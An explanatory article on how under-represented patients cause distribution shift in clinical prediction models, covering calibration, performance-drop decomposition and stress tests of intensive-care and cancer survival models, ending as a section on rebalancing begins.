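# Under-represented patients in clinical prediction models: how distribution shift causes failures and whether more data repairs them

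## How under-represented patients produce distribution shift

A prognostic model uses what doctors know now, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and diagnoses, to estimate a patient's chance of a future outcome, like death in hospital. A diagnostic model estimates whether the patient already has a disease. Researchers produce many of both kinds. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 alone. They add that very few clinical prediction models reach routine use, in part because researchers often fail to evaluate them on the patients they would serve.

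Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. One common source is under-represented patients, who make up a smaller share of the training data than of the patients the model will serve, or are too few for the model to learn from. The most severely ill patients and people with rare diseases are often under-represented. A model can predict poorly for these groups for several reasons, and collecting more data about them fixes some of those problems but not others.

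### How developers fit and judge a model

Developers start with records of past patients whose outcomes they know. They choose a form for the model, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Then they look for the weights that minimize the average loss over all the records. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the actual outcome, and the usual loss for probabilities is much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for an uncertain one.

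Neural networks have far more weights but follow the same principle. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual search procedure, stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small random batch of records and adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. If 1% of the patients are severely ill and each batch holds 32 records, about 72% of the batches will contain no severely ill patients.

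A finished model has to be tested for both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC, or c statistic, which is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk, so that of the patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. A model can have one without the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and hence the AUC, unchanged but makes every estimate wrong by a factor of two. Researchers check discrimination much more often than calibration. The review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (2020) found that 82% of articles testing such scores on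 outside data reported a measure of discrimination, while 18% assessed calibration.

Calibration matters because staff act when a patient's predicted risk passes a set level, the decision threshold. If a clinic regards a missed ovarian cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it should refer every woman whose risk exceeds 10%, the point at which the expected harms of referring and not referring are equal. A model that overstates risk will lead the clinic to refer some women whose true risk is below that threshold. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) uses this same example, overhasty referral to specialised surgery, to explain why poor calibration harms patients.

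### The arithmetic of a small group

Developers normally compute the loss, the AUC and the calibration over the whole dataset. To see what this does to a small subpopulation (a group of patients who share a feature, such as a severity level, a rare disease or a demographic trait), write the average error as a sum over groups:

$$\text{average error} = \sum_g (\text{share of group } g) \times (\text{error in group } g)$$

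Suppose severe patients make up 1% of the training data, and the model errs on 60% of them but only 10% of everyone else. The average error is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.5%, which looks respectable. Halving the error among severe patients, to 30%, would be a large clinical improvement, but it would lower the average by only 0.3 percentage points, to 10.2%. Reducing everyone else's error from 10% to 9.7% would lower the average by about the same amount.

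In a ward where 40% of patients are severe, the unrepaired model's error would be 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 10% = 30%, almost three times its error in development. The whole rise of 19.5 points comes from the change in the groups' shares, since neither group has itself changed. This is a pure subpopulation shift, in which the same groups appear in different proportions. The repaired model would err on 18% of patients in that ward, so the repair would reduce error by 12 points there, compared with 0.3 points in development.

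Minimising average error can still serve severe patients well if the model is flexible enough to distinguish them from the rest. Such a model could improve their predictions without worsening anyone else's, and even a 0.3-point reduction in average error is worthwhile. Problems arise when improving predictions for one group worsens them for the other. A simple model may have a single weight for blood pressure that applies to every patient. Fitting to minimise average error will then rule out a change that halves the severe patients' error but raises the error of the rest from 10% to 10.4%, even though the change would be worthwhile for the ward. Reweighting addresses this conflict by making errors on some patients count more during training, without changing the records.

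The number of patients from a group matters separately from the group's share of the data. If a group makes up one per cent of the records, a dataset of 2,000 includes only 20 of its patients, too few to establish how extreme values of age, lactate and blood pressure combine. A dataset of two million includes 20,000, which is probably plenty. Counting each of the 20 patients fifty times gives them more influence on the model but adds no information.

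### Four problems that are easy to confuse

A rare outcome, or class imbalance, is the most familiar of the four. For example, *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) notes that most studies predicting death within 30 days of cardiac surgery face a severe imbalance between deaths and survivals. If 3% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 97% accurate but useless for identifying who is at risk. But a rare outcome is not in itself a distribution shift. If the death rate is 3% in both the training data and the hospital that uses the model, low predicted risks are correct.

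A rare group is different from a rare outcome, because the outcome may be common within the group. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) point to decision tools that were developed using data from mostly white patients and later used by hospitals in much more diverse populations. Severe patients are also rare in the records, but many of them die. Balancing the numbers of deaths and survivors therefore does not necessarily balance the groups.

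Some regions of the input space have no training cases at all. Collins and colleagues mention researchers who tested a model in children after it had been developed for adults. Such a model can only extrapolate from the patterns it learned in adults, and reweighting the training data doesn't help because there are no children's records to reweight. Something similar can happen with adult patients at the far end of a critical zone (a range of a vital sign that medicine regards as dangerously low or high), and researchers have tested intensive-care models there.

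Finally, in a conditional shift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. Collins and colleagues explain that when surgical technique improves and more patients survive their operations, a model fitted to older records overstates the risk. This can happen even when no group is missing from the data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data look different there and reweight the training data to match, but this has little effect. The right repair was to calibrate the measurements, because the two hospitals use different monitors that give different numbers for the same patient. Treatment can also distort the relation between inputs and outcomes within the training data, when severely ill patients have better recorded outcomes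 because doctors treated them more intensively (confounding by treatment).

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, as when developers train a model on younger patients and a hospital applies it to older ones. Conditional shift is also called concept shift.

### Splitting a performance drop into three parts

In practice these problems occur together, and Butler and colleagues think this is the norm in healthcare. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose a way to measure how much each one contributes. Their method needs a finished model and cases with known outcomes, some held out from the training source and some from the place of use, which they call the target.

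The difficulty is one of comparing like with like. To find out whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, an analyst has to look at people with the same inputs in both places, and for people who occur in only one place there is nobody to compare. So Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution, an imaginary population rich in the cases that are common in both places and poor in the cases that are rare in either. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ say how common the inputs $x$ are in training and target, the shared population contains them in proportion to

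$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Write $R_P(x)$ for the model's average loss on people with inputs $x$ in the training source and $R_Q(x)$ for the same thing in the target. Averaging over the training, shared and target populations ($P$, $S$ and $Q$) gives

$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P] = \big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+\big(E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]\big)+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term is large when the target population has more of the cases that were already hard to predict in training. The second term measures conditional shift, because it holds the population fixed and changes only the relation between patient features and the outcome. The third term is large when the model does badly on cases that are common in the target population but rare or unseen in training.

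Nobody can draw a sample from an imaginary population, so the estimates come from reweighting the two real ones:

1. Compute the model's average loss on the held-out training cases and on the target cases. These are the two ends of the chain.
2. Pool both sets and note the fraction α that comes from the target.
3. Train a second model, the domain classifier, to guess from the inputs alone which set a case belongs to. Its estimated probability that the answer is "target" is π(x).
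4. Give each training case the weight π(x) and each target case the weight 1 − π(x). If the two sets differ in size, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)). A training case that could never pass for a target case now counts for almost nothing.
5. Average the losses again with these weights, which yields the two middle quantities.
6. Subtract each quantity from the next one in the chain.

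Cai and colleagues use 2018 US census data to demonstrate distribution shift in a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In one experiment, they train the model only on people aged 25 or under and apply it to the general population. In a milder version, the training data include all ages but over-represent young people. In a third experiment, they train a model on data from West Virginia, leaving educational attainment out of the inputs, and apply it to Maryland.

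| Part of the drop in accuracy, in percentage points | Only ages up to 25 in training | Ages up to 25 over-sampled | West Virginia to Maryland | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent hard cases | 0.23 | 2.03 | 0.78 | Reweight the existing data |
| Conditional shift | −0.01 | 0.27 | 6.29 | Label new target cases, or add a missing input |
| Cases rare or unseen in training | 17.21 | 5.15 | 1.35 | Collect the missing cases |

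When the training data include only young people, nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from cases that were rare or unseen in training. This is plausible because most people under 25 are still in school, so their employment is easy to predict, and the model had no older people in its training data. Cai and colleagues fitted a new model on more data from all ages, and accuracy on the general population rose from 66% to 73%. In the milder version of this shift, they reweighted the data they already had, and accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. Reweighting added no data but reached higher accuracy on the same kind of target, which is odd, so the direction of these gains is more reliable than their size.

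In the milder version, reweighting worked even though the largest part was still the one for rare or unseen cases (5.15 points against 2.03), because older people were present in the training data and merely outnumbered. The table of remedies therefore can't be used as a lookup rule. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two parts that concern the mix of inputs can be somewhat arbitrary. For the invented ward, the formula likewise assigns about 0.8 points of the 19.5-point rise to more frequent hard cases and 18.7 to rare or unseen ones. Whether reweighting would be enough there depends on how many severe patients are in the training records, which the split alone doesn't show.

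Collecting more patients may not fix a model that lacks a relevant variable, as an example from employment prediction shows. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. A model without education as an input can't distinguish people who differ only in that respect. Adding education to the West Virginia training records raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, with no new training records from Maryland. More West Virginia records without education would not have fixed the problem.

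A high error can also mean that a group is hard to predict for anyone. In an online supplement Cai and colleagues deal with this by measuring regret, the gap between a model's loss and that of a reference model fitted specifically to the population in question. They took a model for all ages and compared people up to 25 with people of 18 and over. Accuracy was worst in the overlap, from 18 to 25, when some people are in school and others are not, and it recovered among older adults. Regret kept growing all the same. The model was falling further behind what was achievable just where its accuracy was improving. (The 60% error in the invented example can't be put down to hard cases alone, incidentally. On a yes-or-no outcome, reversing every prediction would bring it down to 40%.)

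The method handles only one training source and one target, and it works only for losses that are averages over cases. This excludes worst-group performance, which is the model's performance on the subpopulation where it does worst. The method also requires the source and target populations to overlap. If the domain classifier can tell the two sets apart with near certainty, there may be almost no shared population, and where the overlap is thin, the estimates depend on a few records. For the model trained on adults and applied to children, conditional shift may be impossible to measure.

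The size of a part does not show its cause either. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) search for the subgroup that loses accuracy and then for the variables behind the loss. In a model that predicted hospital readmission, accuracy dropped by 15.4% in a subgroup of 41.8% of the target patients, apparently because the mix of inputs had changed. The cause was an input that had been extracted incorrectly from the records. After Singh and colleagues corrected the extraction, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

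### Why a test set from the same source misses the failure

The usual check is to split the records at random, fit the model on one portion and test it on the other. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two portions independent, since both come from the same source. The check therefore misses the model's failure on a rare group. Severe patients make up 1% of the test set, as they do in the training set, so the invented model's error rate is about 10.5% on both, and the 30% error rate appears only in the ward.

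Collins and colleagues urge researchers to report performance in key subgroups, which here would mean testing the model on severe patients separately. At a 1% share, however, a test set of 1,000 patients contains only about ten severe ones. If the model errs on six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate in that group runs from roughly 26% to 88%, so the model could be mediocre or disastrous. The review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (2019) cites advice that a test on outside data should include at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200. If half of the severe patients die, reaching 100 deaths in that group requires 200 severe patients, and therefore a test set of 20,000.

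Testing at another hospital is better, and it usually shows worse performance. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies tested on outside data, and that where a direct comparison was possible, the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. But another hospital may have a similar mix of patients. The ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in adults with COVID-19, was developed using 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK and tested on each region in turn after being fitted on the other eight. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, which suggests that the model transfers well between regions, but a group that made up 1% of every region would also have made up 1% of every test. The guidance collected in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction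 models* (2022) accordingly treats a test population with a different range of severity as the stronger test of whether a model will transfer.

Records can lack outcomes as well as patients. A hospital learns whether a patient has a raised troponin level only if a doctor orders the test, so a group that doctors seldom test has few usable records even when it is common on the ward. Ulichney and Coston call this the selective labels problem and built an estimator of model error that corrects jointly for it and for a change in the mix of patients. They trained models on one American hospital's intensive-care records and estimated the error at three hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. For raised BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, the error measured at the original hospital was well below their estimate for two of the three. The true error is unknown because untested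 patients have no recorded result. The estimator assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same everywhere and that every kind of patient in the new hospital occurs in the old one too, so it cannot estimate the error for a group wholly absent from the original records.

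## Intensive-care and cancer models tested on severe cases

When a test set has too few severe patients to evaluate a model, researchers can create artificial ones. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) altered the vital signs in survivors' records to describe dangerously ill patients, then checked whether the predicted risk of death rose. They were testing responsiveness, which is whether a model's predicted risk changes adequately when a patient's condition changes substantially. Most of their models did badly, and the researchers attribute this to training on patient records alone, without medical knowledge.

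Responsiveness can conflict with robustness, which machine-learning researchers test more often. Adding a little noise to a robust model's input barely changes its output. One measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Pias and colleagues warn that minimising it could make a clinical model even less sensitive to real changes in a patient. A model that gave every patient the same risk would have the best possible Lipschitz constant, zero, but would be useless for identifying patients at higher risk.

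### The records and the models

The main dataset comes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) introduced a benchmark, built from this database, for predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The benchmark contains 21,139 stays, of which 2,797 (13.2%) ended in death, and 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood glucose.

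Some of their choices made severe illness rarer in the data. They excluded every stay shorter than 48 hours, so the records include nobody who died in the unit within the first two days. They also removed extreme outliers, most of which were presumably recording errors. For the neural networks, they filled gaps with the patient's last measurement or, if there was none, a preset normal value, and flagged the filled-in values. Pias and colleagues found that most vital signs in the training data clustered around central values, with few in the critical ranges, and that each sign, taken alone, had a fairly similar distribution in patients who died and patients who survived. A single abnormal value in these records may therefore be a weak predictor of death.

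They trained a second set of models on eICU, a database from many hospitals, with 30,681 stays and 11.5% deaths. Three kinds of model got the most thorough tests:

- Logistic regression can't read a time series, so it receives 714 summary numbers instead: six statistics (such as the minimum, maximum and mean) for each of the 17 variables over seven stretches of the 48 hours.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads the record hour by hour and carries a running memory forward. This one has 7,569 weights.
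- A channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them. It has 153,025 weights.

Each model outputs a risk between 0 and 1, and a risk above a threshold counts as an alert. The researchers used records set aside for tuning to calibrate the outputs and then pick a threshold that balanced missed deaths against false alarms. The threshold was 0.22 in the single-sign tests.

### Building severe patients from healthy ones

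Pias and colleagues built every test patient from a seed, the record of a real MIMIC-III patient who survived. For most tests, they picked five seeds at random from survivors whose vital signs were healthy on average and fluctuated no more than usual.

To make a single-sign test, they varied one sign across its whole observed range in steps of one. At each step they generated 48 hourly values scattered around that level, replaced the seed's own values with them and left everything else unchanged, which gave 7,075 records. They made another 42,500 by changing two signs together, and 126,950 by changing several at once. In the most extreme of these, six signs (both blood pressures, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature) are in their critical zones. A further 970 records vary the patient's level of consciousness.

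The last twelve patients came from gradient ascent, which holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the patient's record in small steps to raise the loss. For a healthy survivor the correct answer is "survives", so raising the loss also raises the LSTM's predicted risk of death. The researchers started from three more survivors and produced patients who get worse over the 48 hours. In nine of them one vital sign worsens (falling systolic pressure, faster breathing or falling temperature), and in the other three, three signs worsen together.

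### Results on vital signs

| Model | Correct with one abnormal sign | Correct with several abnormal signs | Deteriorating patients detected, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 |

The models' ranking reverses between the columns. The channel-wise LSTM hardly responded to single abnormal signs. Its mean predicted risk was 0.05 for very fast breathing and between 0.01 and 0.08 for a body temperature below 34 °C, far below the threshold and below the dataset's overall death rate of 13.2%. Abnormal glucose and low blood oxygen made almost no difference to its predictions. However, when six signs moved into the high critical zones together, its predicted risk rose above the seed's in more than 90% of cases. Pias and colleagues suggest that several abnormal signs give a model more information.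 That seems right, and it fits the records, in which a failing patient usually has more than one thing wrong.

Of the three models, only the plain LSTM gave a U-shaped risk curve for systolic pressure, with higher risk at both extremes. It reacted to fast breathing and low temperature, but missed slow breathing, high temperature, low oxygen and abnormal glucose. The average activation of its last 16 units differed by only 0.01 to 0.04 between normal and critical zones for most signs, and by 0.14 to 0.16 for low temperature and fast breathing. The network therefore carries hardly any signal of danger for most signs, and lowering the alert threshold would not restore that signal.

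The three models together got 16 of 36 right (44%) on the deteriorating patients. The LSTM's lead here is weak evidence, because the researchers used its gradients to generate these patients. Its average predicted risks for the patients it detected were 0.22 and 0.23, right at the threshold. The method tends to produce records near the threshold because it moves them towards the model's decision boundary.

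A transformer, a newer kind of network that compares all the hours with one another at once, reacted more than the LSTM. Its predicted risk rose for high systolic pressure, low temperature and, though only late, fast breathing. Like the LSTM, it did not respond to slow breathing or high temperature. Two tree-based models, XGBoost and AdaBoost, scored well on the ordinary test set but barely reacted to changed vital signs. A third, random forest, responded well to most signs on both intensive-care datasets, although the paper's discussion lists it with the unresponsive models. If random forest did respond well, the patient records must contain at least some of the information that the other models failed to use, because all the models learned from the same patients.

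### Why a linear model cannot treat both extremes as dangerous

Breathing 6 times a minute is dangerous and so is breathing 40 times a minute, while 16 is normal. Write $v$ for the breathing rate and $w$ for its weight. The score, which is the sum that logistic regression turns into a probability, is then

$$\text{score}(v) = b + w\,v,$$

where $b$ stands for everything else about the patient. A higher score always means a higher predicted risk. The graph of the score is a straight line, so the score at 16 must lie between the score at 6 and the score at 40. It can't be lower than both. If $w$ is positive, slow breathing looks safer than normal breathing, and if $w$ is negative, fast breathing does.

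With the 714 summary numbers as inputs, logistic regression's score still follows a straight line as a vital sign rises, because the test patients stay near one level for 48 hours. Raising that level by $d$ raises the minimum, the mean and the maximum by about $d$ each, and leaves the spread and the number of measurements unchanged. The score therefore changes by about $d$ times the sum of those three weights. The model could learn a negative weight for the minimum and a positive one for the maximum, but this would give a high risk to a patient whose breathing swings between extremes, not to one who stays at either extreme. This matches the results, in which logistic regression responded to at most one end of the range for every sign.

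More patients don't help, because they only make the estimate of the best straight line more precise. If very slow and very fast breathing are equally common and equally deadly, that line is nearly flat. Adding many patients with slow breathing would tilt it to fit them and make the predictions for fast breathing worse. A developer can improve the model by replacing the breathing rate with two numbers, how far it is below normal and how far above. The model can then learn a weight for each from the existing records. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected linear models to improve with more elaborate inputs.

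When several signs change at once, logistic regression adds their linear effects. Pias and colleagues report that 13 of the model's 17 variables, including temperature, have negative weights. When all six signs moved into their high critical zones, the model predicted a *lower* risk than for the healthy seed in every case. It also ranked last in the low critical zones. The negative weights alone do not explain that result, since they should make the model better suited to low values.

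Neural networks can represent a U-shaped curve, and the LSTM did so for systolic pressure, so something other than the models' capacity must explain why the curves are missing for the other vital signs. The obvious possible cause is that the data included too few patients with extreme values, but a weak link between any single sign and death in the records would have the same effect.

### The coma scale

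The Glasgow Coma Scale rates a patient's consciousness by scoring eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6. A total of 3 to 8 means a severe injury, 9 to 12 a moderate one, and 13 to 15 a mild one or none.

The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk close to zero for 15 of the severe combinations. Its predicted risk could also rise when a patient's score improved. For a patient with normal eye opening, normal speech and no movement (4, 5 and 1, a total of 10), it predicted a risk of 0.01. When the movement score improved to 3 and nothing else changed, the predicted risk rose to 0.58. The plain LSTM made a similar mistake. It gave a patient with scores of 1 for eyes and movement a much higher chance of survival than a patient with scores of 2 for both and the same speech score.

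These are the most convincing failures in the study because predicted risk should not fall when a patient gets worse, whatever the correct risk is. However, some of the combinations are odd. For example, a patient who talks normally but cannot move at all may be paralysed, and there are probably few such patients to learn from.

Logistic regression did well here, predicting a risk of at least 0.3 for every severe case and low risks for the mild ones. Pias and colleagues conclude that simple models may suit categorical data. A more specific explanation is that risk moves in one direction along the coma scale, which a straight line can represent. Logistic regression also received the scores as ordered numbers, whereas the neural networks received a separate yes-or-no input for each possible score. The networks therefore had to learn from patient data that a 2 lies between a 1 and a 3, with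 few examples of the rare scores. Giving the networks ordered numbers would be easy to try before collecting more data.

### Breast and lung cancer

The cancer models predict whether a patient will survive five years. They were trained on data from SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's registry programme. The breast cancer data cover 248,751 patients, of whom 12.7% died, and the lung cancer data cover 205,555 patients, of whom 84% died. The main model is a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) with two layers of 20 units. For breast cancer, a predicted chance of survival below 0.71 triggers an alert.

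Enlarging the tumour in a surviving patient's record never triggered an alert, whatever the size. Adding cancerous lymph nodes triggered one in 74.4% of the cases at stage N3, the most extensive, and in none of the 816 cases at stages N1 and N2. With tumour size, lymph nodes and grade all set to severe values, the model raised an alert for 90% of the records from survivors and 98.9% of those from patients who had died. The lung cancer model raised alerts much more often, in 80.1% of cases for tumour size and 92.9% for lymph nodes, but most lung patients in its training data died, so its predictions were already close to death before the records were changed.

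Grade describes how fast the cancer cells grow and spread, and grade 4 is the worst. The researchers gave every patient in their 24,875-record tuning set the same grade.

| Grade assigned to everyone | Alerts among patients who in fact survived | Alerts among patients who in fact died |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 63.9% |

Pias and colleagues object that there are too few alerts and that grade 4 gets fewer than grade 3. They suggest that data imbalance may have caused the second problem, since the whole dataset has 81,749 patients with grade 3 and only 3,002 with grade 4.

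The paper's own counts suggest a different interpretation. Of the 3,002 patients with grade 4, 2,362 (78.7%) survived, compared with 80.9% of those with grade 3. A perfectly calibrated model that used only the grade would therefore predict 79% survival for grade 4. Because this is above the threshold of 0.71, the model would raise no alert and would fail the test every time. Survival in the two grades is also so close that predicting slightly higher survival for grade 4 than for grade 3 is a minor error. And although patients with grade 4 are a small share of the data, 3,002 patients and 640 deaths are not small numbers.

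The labels for tumour size have the same problem. Any tumour from stage T1 upwards counted as a sign of low survival, and T1 includes tumours under 20 mm. Everyone in this dataset has breast cancer and 87% survived five years, so a model that predicts survival for a patient with one small tumour and no affected lymph nodes is probably right.

Many of the large tumours are implausibly large. The sizes run up to 986 mm, the largest value in the registry, and the number of test cases in each stage is consistent with sizes spread evenly over that range. If so, about nine in ten of the tumours are more than 10 cm across. The model's failure to respond at any size is still a flaw, because a tumour of 6 or 8 cm is possible.

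### What the 66% refers to

The study became known for a finding in its abstract, that the models predicting death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reported that the models recognised 34% of patient injuries on average. The university's press release, Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), made the broader claim that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if hospitals used current models.

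The article does not make clear which tests and models the average covers. Averaging the three main models gives these candidates:

| Tests | Share missed |
|---|---|
| One abnormal sign | 67.4% |
| Several abnormal signs | 59.6% |
| One or several abnormal signs, all six results averaged | 63.5% |
| Deteriorating patients | 56% |

The single-sign tests come closest but don't match. The article calls the coma-scale cases "injury", so the average may include them too, but the main text gives no average for them.

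However it was calculated, the headline figure cannot support the press release, because it describes constructed records and the researchers decided how many of each kind to make. The lymph-node tests for breast cancer show how much that decision matters. The model got 66.4% of all the N1 to N3 cases right (the resemblance to the headline figure is a coincidence), but only because 6,780 of the 7,596 cases were N3. When the three stages are weighted equally, it gets 24.8% right. Neither figure estimates how many patients a hospital would miss. That estimate would require the mix of patients in a real hospital.

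### Death labels and implausible patients

The intensive-care tests share the labelling problem of the cancer tests. Pias and colleagues labelled a record "death" if its vital signs stayed in a critical zone taken from published reference ranges. Doctors looked at 18 of the 177,507 records. Two of the article's co-authors gave the medical feedback in video interviews, so the check was not independent either.

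Many patients with signs outside the reference range leave intensive care alive. If 18% of patients with some abnormality die, a model that predicts an 18% risk for each of them is right, but every prediction would count as a failure on this test because it is below the threshold of 0.22. The doctors estimated risks between 0 and 1 for their 18 cases. Similar estimates for a few hundred more cases would allow a fairer comparison of predicted risk with expected risk.

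The percentages also don't account for false alarms. The critical-zone records are all labeled "death", so a model that raised an alarm for every patient would score 100% on them.

It is also unclear whether such patients exist. A typical single-sign record describes someone who breathes far too slowly for 48 hours while oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure all stay normal. Usually the other signs would become abnormal too. Intensive-care staff would also have intervened long before then, and the benchmark excluded stays in which the patient died within those two days. The models may therefore never have seen such a record because hardly any patient produces one, in which case a poor prediction for it does little harm. Pias and colleagues answer that their test cases represent conditions that could occur in real life. This is easier to accept for the tests with several abnormal signs, where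 the best model got 69.3% right.

The number of records also makes the results look more precise than they are. All the records derive from eight survivors, and the article's error bars show how much the results vary between training runs and test sets. If one of the five main seeds were unusual, thousands of tests would share its peculiarity.

Some of the findings hold despite these problems. However the cases are labelled, it is hard to defend a predicted risk of 0.01 to 0.08 for someone whose body temperature stays below 34 °C for two days, or a predicted risk that falls when six signs become dangerously high.

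### How far the test patients lie from the training data

Pias and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to show that their test patients differ from the training data. For one variable and two groups of equal size, this distance is the average gap between values when both groups are sorted and paired in order, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. If every patient's heart rate went up by 30 beats per minute, the distance would be 30. They computed the distance for each variable and took the mean, which was 12.4 between the MIMIC-III training data and the ordinary test set, and 33.4 between the training data and the patients with several abnormal signs.

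The larger figure confirms that the constructed patients lie further out than the ordinary test patients do. That was the purpose of constructing them, and it supports the complaint that an ordinary test set hardly covers such conditions. (A random split should leave two almost identical groups, so 12.4 is itself surprisingly high, and the article does not explain it.)

The test patients' distance from the training data is weak evidence about why the models fail, because all three models were tested on the same patients at the same distance and got 6.2%, 45.7% and 69.3% of them right. The form of the model explains much of logistic regression's failure, and that part would remain even if the training data extended as far as the test patients.

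The authors think the breast cancer model may have done so much better partly because the breast cancer patients with three severe features were closer to their training data, at a distance of only 9.8. But the breast cancer and intensive-care distances are on different scales, since one is a mean over millimetres and lymph-node counts and the other a mean over blood pressures and glucose levels. It makes more sense to compare each distance with the one for the ordinary test set from the same source. The ordinary breast cancer test set had a distance of 2.1, so the severe breast cancer patients were 4.7 times as far from the training data as ordinary test patients, compared with 2.7 times in intensive care. On this measure, the breast cancer model did better on the larger shift.

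Measuring the distance between inputs also cannot detect a conditional shift, which is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. The researchers assigned the test patients' outcomes by rule, whereas doctors had treated the patients in the training data. If treatment often saved severe patients, a model could fail the test because it had learned its training data correctly.

The one repair the study tested, retraining with rebalanced data, brought little improvement. For the longer term, the study favours building medical knowledge into the workflow through rules, filters or language models.

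### Real patients

When severe patients' outcomes are known, a model can be tested on them without invented labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a related model on MIMIC-III that predicts every hour whether a patient will die within the next 24 hours, with an AUC of 0.91. They plotted its predictions over the last 100 hours of 100 randomly chosen test-set patients who had died in intensive care. In many cases the predicted risk was high days before death. In many others it rose only in the last few hours, and in a few it was still not high in the final hour.

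A model with an excellent overall score missed real patients who were about to die, so the blind spots are not an artefact of made-up patients. But "a few" out of a hundred is far below 66%, and some deaths come so suddenly that no model could predict them from vital signs. The two figures also measure different things, since this model used data from the patient's latest hours, while the models in the constructed tests were given 48 hours of data and had to predict death at any later point in the hospital stay.

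*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) used data from two trials with 2,159 patients who had a traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. A logistic regression fitted to a random 80% of the patients had an AUC of about 0.8 and was well calibrated overall. Rothblum and Yona then fitted a model to the entire dataset without the variable that records hypoxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen before or at admission. This model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia than for those without it.

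They also measured what this does to decisions, using net benefit. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold $t$, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{share correctly treated} - \frac{t}{1-t}\times\text{share treated unnecessarily}$$

The fraction expresses the same trade-off as in the ovarian cancer example and equals one ninth at a threshold of 10%. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. For the patients with hypoxia, using the model was worse at some thresholds than treating everyone or no one.

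The training data included patients with hypoxia, but the model lacked the variable that sets them apart, just as the employment model for West Virginia lacked education. An invented example shows why more patients would not help. Suppose a fifth of patients have hypoxia and 30% of them die, compared with 10% of the others, and none of the model's variables distinguishes the two groups. The model can then do no better than predict a 14% risk for everybody. That prediction is perfectly calibrated overall, but too low for patients with hypoxia and too high for the others, and adding a million more patients would not change it. If doctors treated only patients with a predicted risk of at least 15%, they would treat nobody. Among patients with hypoxia, treating everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18.

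Rothblum and Yona leave the model unchanged and choose the threshold that does the least damage in the worst case, assuming the model's average calibration error is at most α. For thresholds between α and 1 − α, the usual threshold is still best. For a usual threshold t below α, the new threshold is 1 + α − α/t, or the lowest possible value if that is negative. With α = 0.2, a threshold of 18% drops to about 9%, and anything under about 17% drops so far that doctors treat practically everyone. Above 1 − α, the rule raises the threshold instead, eventually so far that doctors treat no one. In the brain-injury data, setting α to 0.2 nearly eliminated the harm to patients with hypoxia.

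In the invented example, if everyone were treated, patients with hypoxia would gain 0.18 each, but the other four-fifths would lose about 0.06 each through unnecessary treatment, making the total slightly negative. Recording hypoxia and treating only the patients who have it would keep the gain without the loss.

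## Oversampling, reweighting and synthetic patients

When a model misses patients who die, developers usually try rebalancing first, because it needs no new records. They duplicate the records of patients who died, remove some survivors, create synthetic deaths from real ones, or give errors on deaths more weight. These methods normally balance the outcome, so that deaths and survivors carry equal weight in training. But patients who die do not necessarily have extreme vital signs, which limits how much balancing helps with the most severe cases.

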